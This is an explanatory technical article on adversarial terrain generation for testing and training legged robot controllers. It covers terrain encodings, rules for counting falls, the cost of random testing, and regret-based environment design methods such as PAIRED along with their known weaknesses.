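# Adversarial terrain generation for testing legged robot controllers

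## What does it mean to search for terrain that makes a robot fall?

Adversarial terrain generation is the automated search for ground on which a walking robot fails. A program builds a patch of simulated terrain, runs the robot's controller across it, scores the run, and uses the score to choose the next patch. The search is called adversarial because the program picks terrain to make the controller fail, but the ground itself may look harmless, such as a staircase with one tall step or a slope that ends in scattered blocks. Some engineers use the search to test a finished controller before putting it on a physical robot. Many more use it to produce training terrain for a controller that is still learning.

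Testing matters because nobody has a general way to prove that a learned walking controller is safe. In *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026) list verification as an open problem in the field and describe a substantial gap between what legged robots do in practice and what formal guarantees cover. Developers therefore have to rely on trials, which can only expose weaknesses that the chosen terrain happens to trigger.

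### The controller

A controller is the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into joint commands. Researchers call a learned controller a policy. According to Frey and colleagues, a policy typically runs 50 to 200 times a second and outputs a target position for each joint, which a motor controller then converts into torque. The policy has to place the feet, time the steps and keep the robot balanced while following a commanded speed.

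A blind controller receives only measurements of the robot's own body, namely joint angles and speeds, the trunk's rotation rate and the direction of gravity. *SleepWalking* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the joint positions can be nearly the same just before a foot meets flat floor, a stair edge or an irregular foothold, though each calls for a different response. The controller therefore depends on its history. For example, if a foot has just struck an edge, that contact is evidence about where the next edge lies.

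Unlike a blind controller, a perceptive controller receives terrain heights or camera images. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Stair Geometry Conditioning for Robust Humanoid Locomotion*, trained humanoid policies with the same network design, reward and learning settings, varying only the terrain input. On simulated stairs, the blind policy succeeded in 52% of trials and the policy with a local height map succeeded in 88%. A terrain that makes one controller fall may therefore be easy for another, so any list of hard terrains is specific to the controller used to produce it.

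### Training on thousands of simulated robots

Most current controllers learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Many projects have since copied the set-up in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021), which simulated 4,096 copies of the four-legged robot ANYmal on one graphics card. The robots earned reward mainly for matching a commanded velocity and lost points for such things as joint torque and collisions. After every 24 control steps, the program pooled the experience of all the robots and updated their shared policy. It did this 1,500 times in under 20 minutes, for a total of about 147 million control steps across all the robots, or 34 days of simulated walking.

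A policy trained under only one set of physical conditions tends to fail on hardware, so Rudin and colleagues also used domain randomisation, which draws those conditions at random from fixed ranges. They gave each simulated robot its own friction coefficient (the largest ratio of sideways to downward force that a foot can apply before it slides), between 0.5 and 1.25, and pushed it every ten seconds. The physical ANYmal then walked up and down stairs using the policy, though they capped its speed at 0.6 metres per second because the height map from its laser scanner was much worse than the simulated one.

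### What counts as a fall

Simulators use different rules to decide when a robot has fallen. Isaac Lab, a widely used robot-training package, includes three tests in *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.terminations*: the body tilts past a set angle, the body drops below a set height, or a forbidden body part touches something with more than a set force. The height test works only on flat ground because it measures from a fixed zero level, so a robot lying on the tenth stair is higher than one standing at the bottom. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026), a benchmark on five simulated quadrupeds, avoids this problem by measuring height from the terrain directly under the trunk. It counts a robot as fallen when the trunk sinks below 0.6 of standing height or tilts too far.

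Rudin and colleagues count any contact of the robot's base as a crash. The example on the *Terminations* documentation page for mjlab, another simulation package, uses only tilt, with a limit of 1 radian (about 57 degrees). A robot that scrapes its belly on a step edge and walks on has crashed under the first rule but not the second.

A robot may also stop in front of a step and stand there until time runs out, neither falling nor crossing the terrain. Gilewicz and colleagues therefore call a run a success only if the robot stays up and finishes at least a set distance from its start. These details matter more in a search than in ordinary testing, because a search maximises whatever the rule counts, and a loose rule can produce many "failures" in which nothing of interest happened.

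### The standard ground

Most controllers train on terrain that engineers designed by hand. Rudin and colleagues chose five families to represent real environments: flat ground, slopes, random roughness, scattered blocks and stairs. Each patch measures 8 by 8 metres. Steps and blocks grow from 5 to 20 centimetres, and slopes steepen from 0 to 25 degrees. Later toolkits add families in which a foot can miss the ground, such as the stepping stones over a pit and narrow beams listed in mjlab's *Terrain*. The quadruped policy in *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) crosses stairs, hurdles, stepping stones and gaps using only onboard sensors.

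The terrain patches usually sit in a grid, with one terrain family per column and one difficulty level per row, starting with the easiest. In mjlab, a patch's difficulty is a number between 0 and 1 that sets values such as step height within the family's range. If step height ranges from 0 to 20 centimetres, a difficulty of 0.5 gives 10-centimetre steps.

The robots move through this grid as they learn. In the version by Rudin and colleagues, a robot that walks off the edge of its patch starts its next run on the next harder row. A robot that covers less than half the distance its commanded speed required moves down to the next easier row. A robot that completes the hardest row moves to a random row, so that the policy does not forget how to walk on easier terrain. A rule that decides what terrain a controller trains on next is called a terrain curriculum. Gilewicz and colleagues call this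 one the de facto standard for legged robots, and it does well in their comparison with methods that generate terrain automatically.

The same terrain families are then used for testing. Rudin and colleagues tested their finished policy on each family, and it had nearly 100% success on stairs with steps up to 20 centimetres and did not climb slopes steeper than 25 degrees. Such results are useful, but they cover only the terrain features that someone chose to vary. Each patch contains one kind of obstacle, so the grid does not include combinations such as a block lying on a staircase or a slope that runs into a trench.

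Terrain features can be much harder to cross in combination than separately. Gilewicz and colleagues use eight numbers to describe a patch of terrain that combines slope, stairs, bumps, trenches and blocks. When they drew all eight at random from their full ranges, the best training method solved 43% of the terrains on one robot, 19% on a second and at most 5% on the other three. Some of those terrains may be impossible for any controller, which is one reason several search methods look for high regret, the gap in performance between the best possible controller and the current one, instead of falls.

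### The search loop and its two uses

The search needs a generator, which is a function that turns a list of numbers (the terrain parameters) into a terrain. Write θ for the parameters, G(θ) for the terrain, and π for the controller. One round goes as follows:

1. The search proposes a setting θ.
2. The generator builds G(θ).
3. The simulator runs π on G(θ), usually several times, because the commanded speed and other conditions vary from run to run.
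4. A scoring rule turns each run into a number s, and the search averages them.
5. The search uses that average to propose the next θ.

The search is for the θ that maximises J(θ) = E[s(π, G(θ), z)], where z is everything random in a run and E is the average over z. If s is 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, J(θ) is the probability that the robot falls on the terrain G(θ).

If terrains are scored only by whether the robot falls, and a good controller survives the first thousand, all of them score zero and the search has nothing to guide it. Graded scores help because they can also separate runs with the same outcome. For example, Li, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, evaluate runs by the percentage error in following the commanded speed and count every moment after a fall as 100% error. A robot that is 10% off its speed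 and falls halfway through scores 55%, while one that finishes without falling, with 30% error throughout, scores 30%.

When the search loop tests a finished controller, its policy π stays fixed. The loop produces a set of terrains on which that controller falls, which an engineer can replay to look for the cause.

When the loop supplies training terrain, π changes between rounds, and terrain that was too hard an hour ago may be trivial now. In Rudin and colleagues' experiments, the policy could cross slopes and walk down stairs after 500 updates but still struggled to climb stairs. After 1,000 updates, it had reached the hardest row of every terrain family. The goal is a better controller, so nobody needs to keep the terrains.

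Testing and training also call for different terrain. A tester looks for terrain that makes the robot fall, but a controller learns little from terrain on which it always falls. Li and colleagues found the same problem in an experiment on running speed over flat ground. Two sampling rules kept assigning speeds at which the robot consistently failed, and it learned almost nothing at those speeds. So a generator that trains controllers well may be a poor tester, and evidence that it works for one use does not automatically show that it works for the other.

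### What random testing costs

The obvious alternative to a search is to draw terrains at random and count the falls, which is enough for a weak controller. The best success rate that Gilewicz and colleagues report on their main random set, at a quarter of full difficulty, is 91%, so failures turn up within a dozen or so draws. Random draws work less well for a good controller because it rarely falls.

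Suppose a robot falls on a fraction p of all terrains. The probability that it completes n independent random runs without falling is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest p that remains plausible at the 95% level. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 1,000 runs without a fall, the true fall rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000.

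Inverting the formula gives the number of runs needed to catch a rare fall. If the robot falls on one terrain in 100,000, then 10,000 random runs have about a 10% chance of including a fall, 100,000 have a 63% chance, and about 300,000 have a 95% chance.

The bound requires independent runs. The random set of Gilewicz and colleagues has 2,048 terrains with eight runs on each, or 16,384 runs. If a controller had passed every run, the bound on the share of terrains that reliably make it fall would be 3/2,048, about one in 680. The denominator is the number of terrains, not runs, because repeated runs on a terrain give information only about that terrain.

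In simulation, 300,000 runs of 20 seconds take some 40 minutes at the speed Rudin and colleagues reached in 2021, learning included. Each run is 1,000 control steps, for a total of 300 million. Building 300,000 different terrains takes extra time, because their simulator holds all its ground in one shared mesh that it cannot easily swap between runs. Simulation time grows in proportion to the rarity of the fall, and reaches about four weeks for a fall that happens on one terrain in 100 million. Collecting a hundred examples of the one-in-100,000 fall, enough to see what they have in common, takes 10 million runs and most of a day. On a physical robot, 300,000 runs would take 69 days of uninterrupted walking, plus the time to lay the ground.

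Random testing can take a long time to find a fall, even in simulation. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing from varied starting poses. Terrain was not a factor in the test. The median agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Seeing a single fall with 95% probability would have taken over 300,000 random episodes, more than the agent had used in training, and the expected wait for a fall was 77 hours.

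Their alternative took six minutes. They trained a network to predict from the starting pose whether the agent would fall, using falls by earlier, clumsier versions of the same agent, which fell often enough to provide training data. Then they drew 10,000 poses, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell, which took a median of 33 episodes. Including the 70 minutes spent training the predictor, the procedure was about 61 times faster than random testing.

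The search deliberately oversamples conditions likely to cause falls, so a fall after 33 chosen episodes does not mean that the robot falls once in 33. Uesato and colleagues estimated the fall rate by weighting each fall. If the predictor made a pose ten times more likely to be tested, a fall from that pose counts one tenth as much. With this correction, they needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's rate to within a factor of three, while random testing needed 510,000. Needing fewer episodes also let them choose between controllers. Of 50 saved versions of the humanoid controller, 36 never fell during random testing, so those tests could not distinguish between them.

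The method assumes that the finished controller fails in ways related to how its earlier versions failed. Where that is false, the predictor steers the search to the wrong places. The paper's second experiment, in which the agent drove a simulated racing car, is closer to terrain search than the humanoid experiment because the starting condition was the shape of the track, described by 12 numbers. Random testing took a median of 1,000 episodes to produce a crash, and testing with the predictor took 5.

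## How is a terrain described so that a program can change it?

Uesato and colleagues could describe a whole racing track with 12 numbers, which kept their search small, but describing ground takes far more. Most simulators store it as a heightfield, a grid that holds one ground height for each horizontal position. In the benchmark by Gilewicz and colleagues, each patch of terrain is a 6-metre square with a height every 5 centimetres, or about 14,400 heights. Setting each height independently at random would almost always produce a field of spikes, and an engineer can learn little from a fall there. Search methods therefore change a much shorter list of numbers, which a generator turns into heights. The search can find only terrain that the generator can build.

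### One formula for the whole patch

The generator in the benchmark takes eight numbers. The robot starts in the middle of the patch on a flat disc, and the terrain fades in between 0.55 and 0.75 metres from the centre. Write δ for the distance past the 0.75-metre mark (zero anywhere inside it) and τ for the fade, which rises from 0 to 1. The height in metres is

h(x, y) = τ · [δ · tan φ + H · ⌊δ/W⌋ + A · n(x, y) + B · b(x, y) − 0.15 · t(δ)]

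where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The terms add up as follows:

- δ · tan φ is a slope at angle φ, anywhere from 20 degrees downhill to 18 degrees uphill.
- H · ⌊δ/W⌋ adds a step of height H every W metres. Steps rise by up to 5 centimetres or drop by up to 8, and are 15 to 60 centimetres wide.
- A · n(x, y) adds smooth bumps and hollows of up to 10 centimetres. The function n is a random field between −1 and 1, and its wavelength, from 0.2 to 1 metre, is a parameter too.
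- B · b(x, y) raises or lowers square blocks by up to 6 centimetres. The blocks are 15 to 60 centimetres across.
- 0.15 · t(δ) cuts a trench 15 centimetres deep every 60 centimetres. The function t is 1 inside a trench and 0 elsewhere, and the trench width, up to 6 centimetres, is the eighth parameter.

With a 5-degree slope, steps 5 centimetres high and 30 centimetres wide, and the bumps, blocks and trenches set to zero, the ground one metre past the start of the features is about 24 centimetres high. The slope contributes 1 × tan 5°, or 8.7 centimetres, and the ⌊1/0.3⌋ = 3 steps up to that point add 15 centimetres.

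The search represents each parameter as a number between 0 and 1, which the generator scales to the parameter's range in degrees or centimetres. This terrain has 0.66 for slope, 1 for step height and 0.33 for step width. To make a terrain easier, the generator moves each number part of the way towards its value on flat ground. At a quarter of full difficulty, the benchmark's main setting, the same terrain has a slope of 1.25 degrees and steps 1.25 centimetres high, and the point that was 24 centimetres high drops to about 5. All lengths also scale with the size of the robot.

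The parameters have plain meanings, so an engineer can tell from them what kind of ground caused a fall, but they can describe only a narrow range of shapes. Slopes and stairs run in rings around the starting point, and a robot that walks straight out meets every step head-on. Every step has the same height, so a staircase can have one tall step only where a random block lands on a step edge. A random seed sets the positions of the blocks and bumps, and neighbouring seeds give unrelated layouts. A search can therefore make the blocks taller but cannot move one of them ten centimetres to the left.

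The generator also cuts off all heights at 30 centimetres above or below the start. The example staircase reaches that limit after 1.2 metres and is flat from there on. The parameter ranges also restrict the terrain. Gilewicz and colleagues evaluate their policies on trenches up to 20 centimetres wide, but no method that trains by choosing these eight numbers can produce such a trench.

### Bumps that the search can place

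To test finished controllers, Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park (2025), in *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm*, gave their search control over where things are. Their terrain is 16 metres long and 8 metres wide, and its height is the sum of eight bumps. Each bump is a Super-Gaussian, a bell curve with an adjustable exponent that can flatten its top and steepen its sides:

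bump(x, y) = w · exp(−(|x′|/σ₁)^(2p₁)) · exp(−(|y′|/σ₂)^(2p₂))

Here x′ and y′ measure the position from the centre of the bump, along the bump's own axes:

x′ = cos α · (x − μ₁) − sin α · (y − μ₂)

y′ = sin α · (x − μ₁) + cos α · (y − μ₂)

The eight parameters of a bump are:

- μ₁ and μ₂ set its centre, which can lie anywhere in a 4-metre square in the middle of the terrain.
- σ₁ and σ₂ set its width in the two directions, from 0.5 to 3 metres. At a distance σ from the centre, the height has dropped to 37% of its peak.
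- p₁ and p₂, from 1 to 4, set how abruptly the sides fall. A value of 1 gives an ordinary bell curve and a value of 4 gives something close to a table.
- α rotates the bump.
- w sets its height, from 25 centimetres down to −25. Negative values dig a pit.

Eight bumps with eight parameters each make 64 numbers in all.

The steepest possible bump has σ = 0.5, p = 4 and w = 0.25. It is 21 centimetres high at 40 centimetres from its centre, 9 centimetres high at 50, and close to zero at 60, with a maximum slope of about 56 degrees. The slope of the gentlest full-height bump, with σ = 3 and p = 1, never exceeds 4 degrees. A single bump cannot form a vertical step, but the heights of overlapping bumps add up. Two of the steepest bumps in the same place have a maximum slope of 71 degrees, and all eight would make a platform 2 metres high.

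Because each bump mostly affects the ground near it, the search can produce a narrow platform or a pit just behind a ridge, neither of which the ring-shaped formula allows. The encoding is poorly suited to regular stairs, which would use up most of the bumps, and it can't represent fine roughness because the narrowest bump is about a metre across. Swapping one bump's numbers with another's leaves the ground unchanged, so the same terrain has 8! = 40,320 descriptions, and two lists that are far apart in the search space may describe identical ground.

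### Tiles with matching edges

Buildings contain flights of stairs, landings and corners that have to meet at the right height, and adding up formulas rarely produces this. Wave function collapse does it by laying tiles under rules about which tiles may sit side by side. The method came from computer graphics and games: *Runtime Evaluation of Procedural Content Generation in an Endless Runner Game* (2026) traces it to Merrell in 2007 and to a popular implementation by Gumin in 2016. The version in *Challenges in 3D Data Synthesis for Training Neural Networks on Topological Features* (2025) runs as follows:

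1. Every cell of a grid starts with the full list of possible tiles.
2. The program picks the cell with the fewest tiles left, choosing at random if several tie, and gives it one of those tiles at random.
3. It removes from the neighbouring cells every tile that no longer fits. If a neighbour's list shrinks, the program checks that cell's neighbours too, and continues until nothing changes.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until every cell has a tile. If some cell runs out of options, the program backs up or starts again.

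In *PGTT*, Ntagkas, Kiourt and Chatzilygeroudis (2025) trained a quadruped policy on terrain of this kind. Their grid is five cells by five, and the tiles are straight stair segments, corners and flat floor. The generator also samples the number of steps (two to four), their width (30 to 45 centimetres) and their height. The terrain curriculum has four levels and changes only the step height, raising its maximum from 3 centimetres at the first level to 13 at the last.

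*Learning to walk in confined spaces using 3D representation* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2024) defines a much larger set of 1,570 tiles, including steps, stairs, ramps and rough ground at various heights. Their program uses the terrain heights to work out which tiles may touch, so nobody has to write the rules by hand.

The layouts look like parts of buildings, but they are hard to search because a search makes progress by changing a terrain slightly and checking whether the robot does worse. Swapping a corner tile for a floor tile is not a small change, and replacing one tile can force changes in the cells around it. Both projects drew layouts at random to get varied training terrain, and neither used the method to look for falls.

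### Ground from noise

*Adaptive Diffusion Terrain Generator for Autonomous Uneven Terrain Navigation* (2024) describes a generator that learns terrain shapes from maps of real landscapes. Yu, Xu and Liu built it mainly to train wheeled robots, using a diffusion model, which is a neural network that learns to remove noise. During training, a program adds random noise to a real elevation map in small steps until only noise is left, and the network learns to undo each step. After training on 3,000 elevation maps, the network can turn fresh noise into a new map.

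The noise (the latent variable) has one number for every point on the map, so it is as long as the list of heights itself. Yu and colleagues avoid searching it directly. They take several terrains from the current training set, eᵢ, and add noise to each up to some step k, which gives the noisy maps eᵢ,ₖ. Then they average these maps:

e′ₖ = Σ wᵢ · eᵢ,ₖ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−(sᵢ − s̄)²/σ²)

Here sᵢ is the policy's success rate on terrain i, s̄ is the success rate the designers want, and σ sets how quickly a terrain's weight drops as sᵢ moves away from s̄. Terrains that are much too easy or too hard for the policy have little effect on the average. The network removes the noise from this average, starting at step k, to produce a new terrain that mixes features of the old ones.

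The step k sets how much noise is added. With more noise, the new terrain keeps less of the terrains that went into it, and the network generates more of the ground. The program chooses k = K · (1 − V), where K is the largest step and V measures, from 0 to 1, how varied the training set already is. The new terrains are therefore more unusual when the training terrains are similar to each other.

In simulation, a policy trained this way drove a small wheeled robot to its goal in 87% of trials over 30 landscapes, compared with 67% for a policy trained on a selection of the 3,000 real maps and 43% for one trained on terrain with hand-set parameters. The 30 test landscapes came from the same collection as the 3,000 maps, which puts the policy from hand-set terrain at a disadvantage. The gap between 87% and 67% is more informative because training for both policies used those maps. Yu and colleagues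 also tested the method on a Unitree Go1 quadruped over a 1.2-kilometre outdoor loop. The robot rolled over twice with their policy, 11 times with the policy from hand-set terrain and six times with the manufacturer's own controller. The difference is large, but it comes from one loop.

A diffusion model mostly reproduces the kind of terrain it was trained on, so one trained on landscapes is unlikely to produce a stairwell. Some projects instead have a language model write the terrain as code. Others leave the terrain unchanged and search for a difficult route across it. None of the encodings above includes friction, though it could be added as another parameter.

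### What a grid of heights leaves out

Both formulas and the diffusion model give exactly one height for each position. This kind of description, called 2.5D, cannot represent anything with space underneath, such as a table, a low pipe or a stair tread that sticks out over the step below. Miki and colleagues needed such obstacles, so they built their terrain as a mesh (a surface made of triangles) and placed boxes above the ground. In their simulated tests, a policy that always crouched could not get over obstacles on the floor, and one that always walked at normal height could not get under the boxes, a failure that a search limited to heightfields could not have found.

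The robot's own map often has the same limit. The humanoid in *SOLO* (2026) uses its depth camera to build a map with one ground surface per cell, so the controller could not properly represent a low beam even if the simulator contained one.

When the physics simulator Newton makes a mesh from a heightfield, it turns each grid cell into two triangles, so a vertical step becomes a ramp one cell wide. A 17-centimetre stair riser becomes a slope of arctan(17/5), about 74 degrees, on a 5-centimetre grid, and about 60 degrees on a 10-centimetre grid. The tallest upward stair step that the eight-parameter formula of Gilewicz and colleagues can produce is 5 centimetres on a 5-centimetre grid, which becomes a 45-degree ramp. A foot that would catch on a real edge may slide up this ramp.

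Their narrow trenches are distorted more. A trench less than 5 centimetres wide contains grid points in some places but not in others, so it should come out as a broken row of pits. Each pit can be 10 centimetres wide at the top, since the ground slopes down to the low point from both sides. The pits may be part of the reason no training method reached 50% success at any trench width on two of the five robots. But those robots were not far above 50% even on flat ground, where their best policies succeeded on less than two-thirds of patches.

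The simplest remedy is a finer grid. At 1-centimetre spacing, the 17-centimetre riser becomes a slope of 87 degrees, but the patch has 25 times as many heights. The benchmark's simulator, MuJoCo, also limits contacts to 50 between a heightfield and any one part of the robot and discards the rest, according to MuJoCo's *XML Reference*. The manual therefore advises making terrain features large compared with the parts that touch them, since otherwise a foot can sink into the ground.

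Another remedy is to make the steep faces vertical. Isaac Lab's *omni.isaac.lab.terrains* describes a terrain generator that does this to surfaces whose slope exceeds a threshold, 0.75 (about 37 degrees) by default. The generator moves the grid point at the foot of the face until it lies directly below the point at the top. On the default 10-centimetre grid, this corrects rises of more than 7.5 centimetres and leaves lower steps as ramps. However, the base class for single height-field terrains in Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.terrains.height_field.hf_terrains_cfg* applies no correction unless the user sets a threshold.

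Building the mesh directly avoids both problems and can be efficient. According to Isaac Lab's documentation, height fields are less efficient than meshes, while according to Newton's, they use less memory. These claims rest on different comparisons. Isaac Lab converts its height fields into meshes, so a patch with 14,400 cells becomes 28,800 triangles, while a staircase made of boxes needs 12 triangles per box. Newton's documentation compares a height field with a mesh of the same surface.

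Heightfields also suit a search because they are easy to change. MuJoCo lets a program overwrite the heights while the simulation is loaded, and Gilewicz and colleagues use this to write 256 new terrains in each training round without rebuilding the model. Replacing a collision mesh is slow. *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* (2026) needed an exact mesh, because a simplified shape would have filled in the opening in its terrain. Its program prepares all 24 meshes for each simulated robot in advance (four terrain types at six levels), moves the current one into place and keeps the others below the scene. This works for a fixed set of terrains, but a search that generates a new terrain every round can't prepare its meshes in advance.

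Genesis, another simulator, can convert any mesh into a height map, according to its *Terrain Simulation and Generation*. The conversion removes anything that overhangs the ground.

### Few numbers or many

With eight parameters, trying the lowest and highest value of each in every combination takes 2⁸ = 256 terrains, the number in one training round of the benchmark. With 64, it takes 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion. Practical searches don't try every combination, but extra parameters still add computation. The algorithm that Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues use learns which parameters to change together and stores this in a symmetric table with a row and a column for each parameter. The table has 36 distinct entries for eight parameters, 2,080 for 64, and more than 100 million for 14,400 separate heights. They chose 64 parameters by experiment, as few enough to search efficiently but enough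 to produce a wide variety of terrain.

Yu and colleagues object to short lists of hand-set parameters because they limit how varied and realistic the ground can be. Their own method partly avoids this limit because the network fills in all the heights, while the program sets only the step k and one weight for each terrain in the mix. But these numbers have no physical meaning. An engineer who finds a fall with the eight-parameter formula can lower the step height, leave the rest alone and see whether the robot still falls. The same test isn't possible with a blend of noisy maps, because it has no parameter for step height.

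## What should the search try to maximise?

The score determines which of the generator's possible terrains the search picks. The obvious choices are the number of falls or, where the simulator computes a reward, the lowest return (the total reward a controller collects in a run). Both tend to favour terrain that no robot could cross, because that is usually where a robot does worst.

A search that minimises the agent's return can produce tasks that are impossible to complete. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) reports two examples from training. In a maze task, a program that placed obstacles to minimise the agent's return produced mazes with unreachable goals. In the other, a program applied extra torques to the joints of a simulated one-legged hopper, with a limit that rose from 10% to 100% of the hopper's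 own strength over 300 rounds of training. At the 100% limit the program could make hopping impossible, and the hopper's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

A terrain search that controls the width of a gap will widen it until no robot can jump it. Tight parameter ranges help, but only for the robot they suit. Gilewicz and colleagues chose their ranges using one quadruped, W01-TEK, so that random terrain would be neither trivial nor mostly impossible. Terrain from the same ranges was far too hard for three of the other robots.

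Maximising the worst-case score can favour a bad controller. In an example adapted from Dennis and colleagues, one terrain is passable and the other is not. A robot that stands still scores 0 on both. A robot that walks scores 100 on the first and −1 on the second, where it falls. The robot that stands still has the better worst score. Maximising the average score can instead favour a controller that falls on some terrains. A controller that scores 100 on four terrains and falls on the fifth for 0 averages 80, which beats one that crosses all five, scoring 75 on each.

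### Regret

Regret compares a controller with what was achievable on the same ground. If U(π, θ) is the average return of controller π on terrain θ, and π*_θ is the best possible controller for that terrain, then

Regret(π, θ) = U(π*_θ, θ) − U(π, θ)

On impossible ground even the best controller fails, so regret is close to zero. Nobody knows π*_θ for a real walking task, so a second controller often stands in for it. Call the controller of interest the protagonist and the stand-in the antagonist, and suppose they score as follows:

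| Terrain | Protagonist's return | Antagonist's return | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 cm gap | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 m gap | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A search that minimises the protagonist's return picks the 3-metre gap, while one that maximises regret picks the 20-centimetre gap, where the antagonist has shown that a robot can do better. The regret estimate can be too low, because the antagonist may not be the best possible controller. If some controller could score 10 on the 20-centimetre gap, the true regret there would be 8.

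Maximising regret also tends to select easy terrain. On a 40-centimetre gap the antagonist might score 6 and the protagonist 2, a regret of 4, so the search stays with the 20-centimetre gap until the protagonist can cross it. Dennis and colleagues note that this happens when the reward includes a bonus for efficiency, because the antagonist then scores highest on easy terrain. This gives a controller in training a curriculum of increasingly difficult terrain. It also helps a tester, because a simple terrain that causes a fall has few features that could be responsible.

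### Three learners

Dennis and colleagues built a training method on this idea and called it PAIRED, for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design. They also named the wider problem unsupervised environment design (UED), in which a teacher program proposes training environments to suit the learner. PAIRED trains three policies at once:

1. The generator outputs a setting of the terrain parameters.
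2. The protagonist and the antagonist each run several times on the resulting terrain.
3. The program estimates regret from the two sets of returns.
4. The generator and the antagonist each receive the regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives minus the regret.
5. All three policies update, and the next round starts.

Neither walker can affect the other's return on a given terrain, so the antagonist can raise the regret only by walking better, and the protagonist lowers it in the same way. Dennis and colleagues also tried giving both agents the ordinary reward instead of regret. The agents then learned to solve more complex mazes, possibly because regret is a noisy signal.

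In tests, agents trained with PAIRED solved an unfamiliar labyrinth in 40% of trials. Agents trained against a program designed to minimise their return solved it in 10%, and agents trained on random mazes never solved it.

Suppose training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where none of the three learners can improve its own score by changing alone, and the generator and antagonist together form the best possible response to the protagonist. The protagonist is then a minimax-regret policy, meaning that no controller could have a smaller worst-case regret over the whole set of terrains. The proof treats the generator and antagonist as one player whose gain is exactly the protagonist's loss, which here is the regret. In a two-player game of that kind, a player's equilibrium strategy also minimises its worst possible loss.

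A small worst-case regret does not guarantee that the robot stays up unless two other conditions hold. First, the lowest-scoring success must beat the highest-scoring failure by more than the spread of scores within either group. Second, a single controller must be able to succeed on every terrain where success is possible. If failures score between −1 and 0 and successes between 75 and 100, that controller has a regret of at most 25 on any terrain, while one that fails on passable terrain has a regret of at least 75 there. The minimax-regret policy must therefore succeed wherever success is possible.

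Walking rewards usually break the first condition. Suppose a robot earns up to one point per second for matching its commanded speed. In a 20-second run, a robot that falls after 19 seconds may score 19 points, while one that finishes clumsily may score 12. A blind robot can break the second condition because it may be unable to distinguish two terrains that need different steps.

### Where the guarantee fails

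The three learners may not converge. Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* that training several policies against each other by gradient steps often doesn't. If the generator and the antagonist fail to coordinate, a weaker result still holds at equilibrium: the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every terrain, since it could always copy the antagonist. But the protagonist then only has to match the antagonist, even if the antagonist has stopped improving.

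The generator is also hard to train. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons. The two students keep changing while the generator learns, and the generator receives a single reward only after it has specified a whole environment, which takes more than 169 choices in the paper's maze task. The generator's output often collapsed to a narrow set of designs.

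Mediratta and colleagues' racing task, in which 12 control points define a track, failed in another way. The generator found tracks that the antagonist could drive and the protagonist could not. The tracks became simpler, but the performance gap remained, and after 5 million steps the protagonist still could not drive simple round tracks that were easy for the antagonist. The regret signal was working as designed, but it stays high on easy tracks if the protagonist never learns to drive them. Mediratta and colleagues therefore also trained the protagonist to imitate the antagonist.

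The generator can also get stuck at the start. If nearly all its early terrain is impossible, both walkers score nothing, regret is zero everywhere, and the generator has nothing to learn from. Dennis and colleagues suspected this when they changed how their generator placed objects in a maze and found that agents solved paths about 15 squares long with one scheme but about 2 with the other.

The proofs assume finite sets of terrains and behaviours, but slopes, step heights and joint commands are continuous. A game with continuous choices is guaranteed to have an equilibrium only under further conditions.

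### How luck looks like regret

PAIRED's estimate of regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return:

estimated regret = max(A₁, …, Aₙ) − (P₁ + … + Pₙ)/n

Dennis and colleagues used the antagonist's maximum score to reduce noise and to reward terrain that is difficult but passable. The maximum also inflates the regret estimate when the antagonist is lucky. For example, if two identical controllers each cross a terrain half the time, score 1 for a crossing and 0 for a fall, and run four times, the antagonist crosses at least once with probability 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.94. Its maximum score therefore averages 0.94, while the protagonist's score averages 0.5. The estimated regret averages 0.44, although the true gap is 0.

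More runs increase this bias. If both controllers cross a terrain 10% of the time, the average estimate is 0.24 with four runs and 0.87 with 32, because the antagonist almost always succeeds at least once in 32 runs. Subtracting one average from the other would remove the bias, but with four runs each and controllers that succeed half the time, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.35. Some implementations, including the one by Gilewicz and colleagues, also replace negative estimates with zero. Doing that to this difference would bring back a bias of about 0.14.

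A single lucky crossing proves that the terrain is passable, but a search that maximises the estimate collects terrain where the outcome depends on chance. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the same risk of a generator overemphasising tasks where the agent does poorly because of randomness.

Gur and colleagues treat whichever controller did better on a terrain as the antagonist, instead of fixing the roles in advance. They compute max(R₁, R₂) − (R₁ + R₂)/2 from one run of each controller. Two identical controllers that each succeed half the time still get an average score of 0.25. With an added penalty for complex websites that neither agent could handle, this version beat PAIRED at website navigation. In the maze experiments by Dennis and colleagues, a flexible antagonist did worse than the original fixed one. The two results come from different tasks, so neither approach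 is clearly better for terrain.

### Scores that need only one controller

A second controller doubles the amount of simulation needed. In the benchmark by Gilewicz and colleagues, PAIRED took 1.8 to 1.9 times as long as the other methods. Most later methods therefore estimate regret from the learner alone, using its critic, a network already used in training to predict how much more reward the robot will collect.

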